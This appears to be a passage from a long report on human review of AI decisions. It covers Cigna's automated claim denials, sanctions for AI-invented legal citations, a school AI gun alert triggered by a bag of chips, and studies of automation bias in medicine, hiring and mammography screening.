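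At the earlier example's error rate of 5%, 20 of the 400 recommendations a day are wrong, and a real review catches ten of them. If hurried physicians catch only two, errors affect eight more patients a day, or 2,000 a year, with losses of £40 million at £20,000 each. The extra 103 hours a day needed for real review would cost about £3.9 million a year at £150 an hour, leaving aside delays and wrongly overturned denials. The catch rates are guesses, and experiments with doctors are a better guide, but the losses would exceed the cost of review even if the guesses were far off.

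The insurer could fix its statement by adding, "We plan for 20 minutes of a physician's time for each denial. If more than 400 cases are waiting, we bring in reserve physicians and approve low-cost, low-risk requests without review. We do not shorten the review." The directors would then have to pay for either the physicians or the extra approvals. Unnecessary surgery can injure people, so the insurer should approve without review only requests such as vitamin tests, which are unlikely to cause harm.

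Before PxDx, Cigna similarly paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than it saved, according to Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had to examine each claim properly, many of those denials would have cost more than they saved. Even at five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 claims denied in 2022 would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100.

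### The case for automation

Muney told ProPublica that manual review "adds administrative expense to medicine", and that Cigna meant the list to stop payments for care that was unnecessary or even harmful. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, who can use them to hold down premiums. Patients have an interest in lower premiums, even though those whose claims are wrongly denied bear most of the cost.

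Automation can also get patients an answer sooner. According to CBS News, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work of approving requests, such as gathering medical information and checking it against patient records. The American Medical Association welcomed using AI to speed up approvals but called on insurers to have a person examine the patient's records before denying care.

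Human decisions may be inconsistent as well as slow. In the inspector general's figures, denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23% across companies. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), a companion report found that the share of appealed inpatient rehabilitation denials that insurers reversed ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences between patients seem unlikely to explain such wide ranges. However, these figures are from 2024, when some insurers already used software, so they do not show that people were less consistent without it. Software would make one insurer treat similar claims alike, but insurers with different rules would still disagree.

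Most of the gain in speed comes from automating approvals, which an insurer can do without automating denials. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by exempting favourable decisions. If Cigna's 94% approval rate also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and the software paid the other 4.7 million without a doctor's review. Requiring Cigna's doctors to read each file before denying a claim would not have delayed any of those payments.

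## Legal work: invented citations at Morgan & Morgan

In US federal court, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe their legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who signs a brief written by AI is therefore responsible for reviewing it, whatever the AI developer's usage policy requires.

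In February 2025 a federal court in Wyoming fined three lawyers whose signatures appeared on a filing full of invented cases. Two of them worked for Morgan & Morgan, a personal injury firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. The firm had already told its lawyers to check any case that AI found for them.

### The filing in Wadsworth v. Walmart

The Wadsworth family sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire they blamed on a hoverboard. On 22 January 2025, their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence or remarks from the jury. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025).

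Rudwin Ayala, the family's lead lawyer, had drafted the motions and uploaded them to MX2.law, Morgan & Morgan's in-house AI platform. His instructions included "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He had never used AI this way before, and he did not check the cases it added. He had already written his argument and wanted citations to support it, so he could complete the task without reading them.

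The motions also carried the electronic signatures of T. Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, and Taly Goody, the local counsel, from another firm. Neither had received a copy before Ayala filed them. Judge Kelly Rankin noted that even a quick look could have raised suspicions. The fake citations did not identify the page relied on, and they gave only a year where the standard format for unpublished cases requires a full date.

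Walmart and Jetson raised the possible use of AI on 29 January. The family's lawyers apparently did not discover the mistake until 6 February, when the court ordered them to explain why it should not punish them. They withdrew the motions the next day. They admitted on 10 February, in *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2025), that their AI platform had "hallucinated", or made up, the cases.

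| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Ayala | Drafted the motions and did not check the cases | $3,000 fine; removal from the case |
| Morgan | Supervised Ayala; did not read the motions | $1,000 fine |
| Goody | Served as local counsel; did not read the motions | $1,000 fine |

Rankin found it understandable that Morgan had relied on a colleague with 15 years' experience, but held that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate the duty to inquire. He treated the lawyers' honesty as a reason for leniency. Withdrawing the motions also hurt their clients, who in effect lost the chance to make the same requests supported by real cases.

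### Why the firm's rule failed

Morgan & Morgan trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the tool in November 2024, according to the *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025). The day after the court's order, the firm sent all its lawyers a message repeating that they must independently verify every case AI identified. Futurism's *Law Schooled* quotes the message, which began, "As we previously instructed you." The firm also warned them that using made-up information in a court filing could get them fired, according to KSL's *AI 'hallucinations' in court papers spell trouble for lawyers*.

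So Ayala broke a rule that his firm had taught him about two months earlier. According to Morgan, he wrongly thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs. That is an easy mistake to make about software that carries the firm's own brand and adds case law on request. If Ayala believed the tool did the research, he may have seen an instruction to verify its results as a formality.

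The rule also depended on Ayala alone. Morgan said he would have required a full check if he had known that Ayala was using AI, but nothing obliged Ayala to tell him. A motion with checked citations looks the same as one with unchecked citations, and the firm had no step before filing where someone would ask for evidence of the check. Morgan and Goody could have reviewed the motion too, but each relied on Ayala.

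A rule that applies only to AI-assisted filings depends on lawyers knowing whether a colleague used AI. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told lawyers to read everything cited in a filing "whether drafted by generative AI or not", according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026). Lawyers can follow that rule without finding out how a colleague wrote the draft.

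### What a click box adds

On 10 February 2025 Morgan & Morgan added a box to its AI platform that lawyers must click at the start of every session. By clicking, they acknowledge the limits of AI and their own obligations, including that they "must independently verify" its output. Rankin said he would probably have imposed similar measures, and he did not pursue the firm.

Unlike training, the box appears when lawyers are about to use the tool, so it reaches those who missed the training or have forgotten it. It would also make it much harder for the next lawyer to claim that they misunderstood what the tool could do.

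But the box appears before the tool has produced any citations, so a click shows only that the lawyer saw a warning. A lawyer who opens the platform five times a day will soon click through it without reading. The box would not have helped Morgan or Goody either, because neither used the tool for these motions.

A prompt would be more effective if it came later and asked for something specific. When a lawyer exports a draft, the platform could list each case it had added, with a link to the court's record and a space for the lawyer to enter the page they had read. Filing staff could then refuse any brief without a completed list. This would take longer than a click, and some lawyers would enter pages they had not read. But that would require a false statement about a particular case, which is harder to make without noticing.

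### What the profession asks of a firm's leaders

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association, applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. According to passages quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, managers must "establish clear policies" on how their firm may use generative AI, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer might only need to reread a paragraph that AI shortened, but has to open any cases that AI found.

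In England, the High Court considered the same problem in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it decided together with a second case on 6 June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other case, 18 of the 45 authorities were fake, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and that the duty also applies when they rely on someone else's research.

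The court also said that guidance alone was not enough. It called on leaders such as heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share offices) and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures". At future hearings of this kind, it will ask whether they have done so. An English firm in Morgan & Morgan's position should therefore expect to explain both what its rule said and how it made sure its lawyers followed it.

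Fake citations have continued to reach UK courts. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October 2026.

### Two more firms with policies

A good policy may protect a firm from punishment without preventing the error. In January 2026 a senior partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing fabricated quotations and inaccurate descriptions of cases. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had used a tool he was testing that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026).

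The firm had banned unapproved AI tools in 2023. Its 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. On 13 November 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, drawing partly on Opinion 512, decided that the firm "did the right thing" and should not be held responsible for a lawyer who bypassed its controls. It fined the partner $2,500, which he must pay himself. He plainly knew the risks, so more training would probably not have stopped him, but a colleague with the power to hold back the brief until someone had read the cases might have.

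An Illinois court was harsher on another firm, which has about 440 lawyers. In December 2025 it fined the firm $50,000 and the partner who drafted the filing $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The firm's policy required lawyers to "meticulously review" AI output, but the partner had used ChatGPT knowing that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer did not consider checking cases to be part of his final review, so each could assume that the other had checked them.

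The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 citations was fake. The opposing side then identified 14 places where a cited case did not support the brief's claim, as well as AI errors in two earlier filings in the same lawsuit. The firm had also once required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief beforehand, but had since relaxed its rules. These facts make the Illinois firm look more careless than the Delaware one and may explain part of the difference in outcome.

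### How common are these cases?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely cited database of such cases. It listed 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and says he does not track every fake citation.

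On 12 October, the database listed 1,492 US cases, of which Vaquill attributed 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases recorded a professional sanction, and some entries are just warnings. The total is therefore not a count of dishonest or careless lawyers.

Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, and he credits better AI models and tools for a recent decline. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. But part of that decline may reflect delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures imply that the database now holds about 940 cases from earlier years, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 in late December 2025. If Charlotin added the roughly 230 extra cases later, the counts for the latest quarters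 will probably grow too. Cases involving US lawyers had also risen, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026.

The database can't be used to estimate how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors judges and opponents missed. It does show that banning ChatGPT would not be enough, since Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the cases involving US lawyers named an AI product sold to lawyers. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in tests published in 2025. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer still can't tell from a citation's appearance whether the case exists.

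### A check that would have worked

A workable citation check has five steps:

1. List every authority and quotation in the draft, regardless of who or what wrote it.
2. Open each authority in a court's records or an established legal database, and confirm its name, court and date.
3. Read the passage the draft relies on, and enough around it to understand the context.
4. Compare quotations word for word, and confirm that the decision is still good law.
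5. Record the page, the checker's name and the date.

The second step would have exposed all eight fake cases in Wyoming. The third step matters because, as Rankin warned, an excerpt from a real case may be the losing side's argument. The record lets the lawyer who signs the brief see what colleagues have checked and recheck a few of the cases. It also prevents the confusion at the Illinois firm, where two partners could each rely on the other.

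Anyone who changes the draft must check the changes too. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. The Delaware partner's corrected brief had a similar fault. It removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

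A firm can reasonably set its tolerance for citations to non-existent cases at zero, because anyone with access to the right database can check whether a case exists, whereas an officer who reviews loans will sometimes misjudge a borrower. As a risk indicator, the firm could use the errors found when someone outside the team rechecks the citations in 20 filings a month. Otherwise it will learn about its errors only from opponents and judges.

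### What the check costs

If we assume that checking each authority takes ten minutes and the checker's time costs $300 an hour, checking the nine citations in the Wyoming motions would have taken an hour and a half and cost $450. Checking the 58 in the Illinois brief would have taken nearly ten hours and cost $2,900. Long or difficult judgments would take more time.

Fines alone give a firm little reason to spend that money. With the Illinois firm's $60,000 in combined fines, checking the brief would have paid for itself only if the chance of punishment was at least 1 in 20. But the median fine or fee award in US lawyers' cases with a recorded sum was $3,000, according to Vaquill. At that amount, checking would have paid for itself only if punishment was almost certain.

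The calculation changes once the firm counts its client's losses. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer repeatedly filed briefs with fake citations, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Lawyers should also read the cases they rely on anyway, so the check adds the full ten minutes only for those who would have skipped the reading. For a lawyer who has read the case, it adds only the time needed to record the check, perhaps a minute per case.

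### How much could software do?

Software can search court records for each citation much faster than a paralegal can. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools built by the non-profit Free Law Project for checking AI's work against these records. Charlotin has also developed his own reference checker.

An analysis by the company LawDistrict found that, of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A tool that only checks whether a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors. If it also compared quotations with the original text, it could in principle catch almost three quarters. It would raise some false alarms, since no database contains every decision.

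The lawyer in the New York trademark case put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Asking a language model to review a brief is different from searching court records, because the model can approve a fake case as fluently as it can invent one. A firm that wants to automate the check should find out which records the software searches and how it reports a case it cannot find.

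Even good software would save a smaller share of the checking time than the share of errors it catches. If finding a case and confirming its details takes two of the ten minutes for each case, automating that work would save just under two hours on the 58-case brief. A person would still need nearly eight hours to read the passages and decide whether they support the argument.

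## Safety decisions: the false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI camera system had flagged a possible gun in his hands, but he had been eating Doritos. School safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

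The county's school system began using the software in 2023. It comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company, and searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Omnilert's own staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it to the school system, whose officials decide whether to involve the police, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

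### Detection, review, message, action

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times in this table.

| Stage | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand |
| Supplier's review | By 7:04 | Omnilert's staff decide that it looks like a gun and forward the alert |
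| School system's review | 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police cancel the alert |
| Message | After the cancellation | The system notifies everyone who received the alert, but the principal overlooks the notice |
| Action | 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
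| Action | 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The report omitted that the gun had only been a possibility and that the reviewers had ruled it out. Allen and three friends filed a lawsuit on 17 November 2026, alleging that police ordered them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) summarises the lawsuit. No court has ruled on the allegations.

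Under the school system's procedure, only its central safety department may confirm or cancel an alert, and the department calls the police only if it confirms one. Principals and other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes". In practice, the principal could also reach the police through the resource officer, and her call would have brought the same officers regardless of whether the reviewers had confirmed the gun or even looked at the alert.

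The supplier's review wrongly let the alert through. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that the object still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it was not one. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Two sets of trained reviewers reached opposite conclusions within about two minutes, so one person's confirmation is weak grounds for telling police that a student is armed.

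### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her officers had already cleared the grounds.

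The lawsuit instead alleges that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. The school system needed a clearer rule on who may overrule its reviewers if she knew about the cancellation, or a better way to deliver their decision if she didn't. In either case, the precinct would have caught the problem if it had checked the alert's status before sending officers.

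The procedure may have been unclear to staff. The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Three days after the incident, she clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. The school system told investigators that it had trained principals in person before turning on the software, but it could not produce attendance records.

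Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each recipient has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one of the 15 misses it is 14%, compared with 3% with three recipients. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but a phone call from one of them is enough to bring the police.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner. He said his district had had no false positives, but he also described alerts about students with toy weapons, so he may count false positives differently from Baltimore County. His team often sends principals a picture and asks who the student is, which uses their knowledge of the students without asking them to decide whether to call the police.

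### What Omnilert and the school system say

Soon after the incident, Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said that the program had done what it was supposed to do and that "humans have to verify" its alerts. County police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

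Each of these statements may accurately describe one part of the chain. But if every part worked as intended and police still pointed guns at a teenager with a snack, the fault lies in how the parts connect, and somebody has to be responsible for that. Omnilert considered its involvement over once the school system marked the alert as resolved.

After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system's spokesperson confirmed to TMZ that it still uses the software in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

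The school system's first changes were mostly reminders. It added instructions about alerts to its annual safety training and told administrators to contact senior safety or school officials with any concerns. The police reminded resource officers of their after-hours procedures. As Morgan & Morgan found with its rule on checking citations, a reminder works only if people remember it when they need it. The Inspector General went further and recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and a switch from text messages to Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system said it would adopt these recommendations.

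The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, which analyses objects, not race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white. The finding does not resolve his question, because a person, not the software, decided to call the police.

### Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts if it searches for something rare. The share of alerts that are real is:

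> guns flagged ÷ (guns flagged + harmless objects flagged)

Suppose a district has 100 schools, whose cameras together check 100,000 objects in people's hands every day. Over a 180-day school year, they check 18 million objects, ten of which are guns. The detector flags nine of the ten guns and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless objects. The right-hand column shows a detector that makes a tenth as many false alerts.

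| | Detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Objects checked a year | 18,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Guns among them | 10 | 10 |
| Guns flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| **Share of alerts that are real** | **0.5%** | **4.8%** |

The first detector correctly identifies 99.99% of harmless objects as harmless, but only 1 in 201 of its alerts is real. With the better detector, 95% of alerts are still false.

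Baltimore County's figures are similar. The Inspector General reported that the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required staff to call the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the rest as false positives. That goes slightly further than the Inspector General's wording, since an alert about a realistic toy gun might be reasonable and still not need the police. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras the Inspector General counted, that would be about one per camera every two years.

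The complaint also says the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A principal could easily read that as a nine in ten chance that a student has a gun. Unless alerts with high ratings are far more reliable than the rest, the true chance is much lower. It would be more useful to tell recipients how many of the last 100 alerts with a similar rating involved a real gun.

How many false alerts a school can tolerate depends on how people respond to them. Baltimore City, a separate school district, uses scanners from another company, Evolv, at the entrances to 27 high schools. They process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for roughly 30% of them, or 4,200 a day, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system*. In one full school year, the scanners found no weapons. The district thinks they deter students from bringing weapons, but they may also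 have missed some. Responding to 4,200 alerts a day is a nuisance if each requires a quick look in a bag, but no district could send armed police to that many.

### To wait or to act

Waiting for a reviewer is usually safe, if inconvenient, when the decision is about a loan or an insurance claim, but when someone has a gun, a two-minute wait may lead to deaths. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm for review "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is a reasonable way to set a detector only if the people who receive its alerts don't treat each one as a gun. Making the system more sensitive also would not help it detect a gun that is out of view, such as the one it missed before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

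In the invented district, there are 200 false alerts for every real one, so acting before review makes sense only if waiting when the gun is real does more than 200 times as much harm as an armed response to a false alert. Suppose a two-minute wait causes a death in 1 of every 100 cases with a real gun, while 1 in 10,000 armed responses to a false alert ends in a death. Waiting would then cause 0.09 deaths a year and acting at once would cause 0.18. These rates are guesses, and acting at once would be better if waiting caused a death in more than 1 in 50 real cases. But the comparison leaves out the fear of students whom police confront by mistake, and the risk that officers who have attended hundreds of false alarms will respond slowly to a real gun.

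Suppose reviewers cancel 98% of the false alerts and confirm all nine guns. The police would receive 45 alerts a year instead of 1,809, and one in five would be real. That is a large improvement for a two-minute delay, though officers should still expect most of the people they meet to be unarmed. It is generous to assume that reviewers never dismiss a real gun. If they dismissed one, the delay could be much longer than two minutes.

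At Kenwood, the review took no more than two minutes, but 13 minutes passed between the alert and the principal's call, and another six before an officer arrived. If Allen had been holding a gun, the response would have been far too slow. The principal's route to the police was slow and also included no check.

A district can also prepare while it waits for a reviewer to check the alert. Staff can follow the person on other cameras and keep students indoors, and neither does much harm if the alert is false. With ten alerts a day across 100 schools, each school would do this about once every two weeks. Police could also drive towards the school and hold back until a reviewer confirms the threat. Ten such trips a day would be hard to justify, so they are better saved for alerts that reviewers cannot settle quickly.

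### What the appetite statement must settle

The invented district's risk appetite statement might read:

> We accept about ten false alerts a day so that our cameras miss fewer guns. Until an alert is reviewed, only the safety team receives it. In the meantime, the team may follow the person on camera and ask the school to keep students indoors, but may not send police to confront anyone. The team has two minutes to decide. If it has not decided by then, the duty manager calls the police and tells them that nobody has confirmed a gun. Nobody calls the police because of a cancelled alert. Anyone who sees a gun in person calls the police at once.

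The two-minute rule matters because reviewers may be ill, busy or asleep. Without it, staff would have to decide for themselves whether an unanswered alert meant there was no danger. But under the rule, police also respond to alerts that are almost certainly false whenever no reviewer is on duty, so the district has to pay for reviewers whenever its cameras are on, including after evening football practice.

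The last sentence protects a teacher who sees a gun that the cameras missed. It also covers a mistaken cancellation, since a witness has better evidence than the reviewer had. If a principal only disagrees with the reviewer about the same picture, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* sensibly proposes that the designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The Committee is one of the groups representing the students.

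### Delivering a cancellation

A separate text message is a poor way to cancel an alert, because the original message stays on the phone looking as urgent as before. The cancellation should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the link after 7:06 sees "CANCELLED: NO GUN" across the video before they can enlarge anything.

According to the complaint, the Kenwood principal took a screenshot of the alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't show later cancellations, so whoever receives one has to check the alert's current status. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling those officers when a call began with an AI alert. A dispatcher who checked the status at Kenwood would have seen that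 the alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes earlier.

The sender also needs to know that recipients have read the cancellation. The complaint says that the principal never acknowledged the notice. The district could require each recipient to acknowledge a cancellation within a minute, and have the safety team phone anyone who does not. But with 15 recipients and ten alerts a day, that would mean 150 acknowledgements a day, and people would soon tap the button without reading. Sending the notices only to three people whose job is to read them would reduce the total to 30.

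The district could measure the share of cancellations that every recipient acknowledges within a minute, and the number of times anyone calls the police about a cancelled alert. After a single such call, the district should stop sending alerts to anyone outside the safety team until it has found out how the call happened.

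## Do reviewers catch the errors? Experiments in medicine, hiring and lending

Prior review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in AI advice and counting how many the reviewers miss. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed most of the errors. But in a large Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it, so the design of the review matters.

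### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

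Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, only three of which had errors added to the flawed advice. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points. It might have been wider if every doctor had read the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

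The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. It also had no untrained group, so although it shows that the course did not prevent the effect, it can't show whether the course reduced it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a training certificate as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

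Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a more routine task, giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, Epocrates reports. That suggests they caught 25% to 35%, well below the 50% assumed in the earlier example of when review is worthwhile, but still enough to justify reviewing the denied treatments in that example.

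Both studies were simulations, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes from consultations supported by a chatbot were almost indistinguishable from notes written without it. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

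### Overruling the AI in the wrong cases

Reviewers can also disagree with an AI system often and still fail to correct its faults. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had added well or repaid generously. About a third chose without AI. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used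 both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the generic AI tended to favour men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

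Yet the professionals often overruled the AI. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. The researchers call this reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". The participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and its bias still influenced their other choices.

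Frequent overrides do not prove that review is good, as the case of the student lender Earnest also shows. Officers also need to know when to overrule the model. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on this, and they tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. A rule such as "An officer reviews every refusal" addresses neither problem.

The experiment was much simpler than the real work. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, never met the applicants, and earned about €4 to €6. An officer with a full file might do better, or might find more reasons to justify a preference.

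Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much stronger influence from AI in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment with 528 participants. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. The White and non-White candidates had matched qualifications. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose both groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

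Because the candidates were about equally good, participants lost nothing by accepting the AI's choice. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have accepted an obviously unqualified candidate. But an employer can discriminate without hiring anyone unqualified, by favoring the same group in every close call. That pattern is likely to show up only when someone later reviews the hiring decisions as a whole.

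Participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes if they first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status.

### Sweden's mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

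Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
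| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, about as expected from the design. Roughly 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, so 100 examinations needed about 110 readings instead of the 200 needed for double reading.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are the best available measure of what the radiologists and the software missed together. Before comparing the groups, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than the rate with double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group therefore met the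 test, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that chance could explain.

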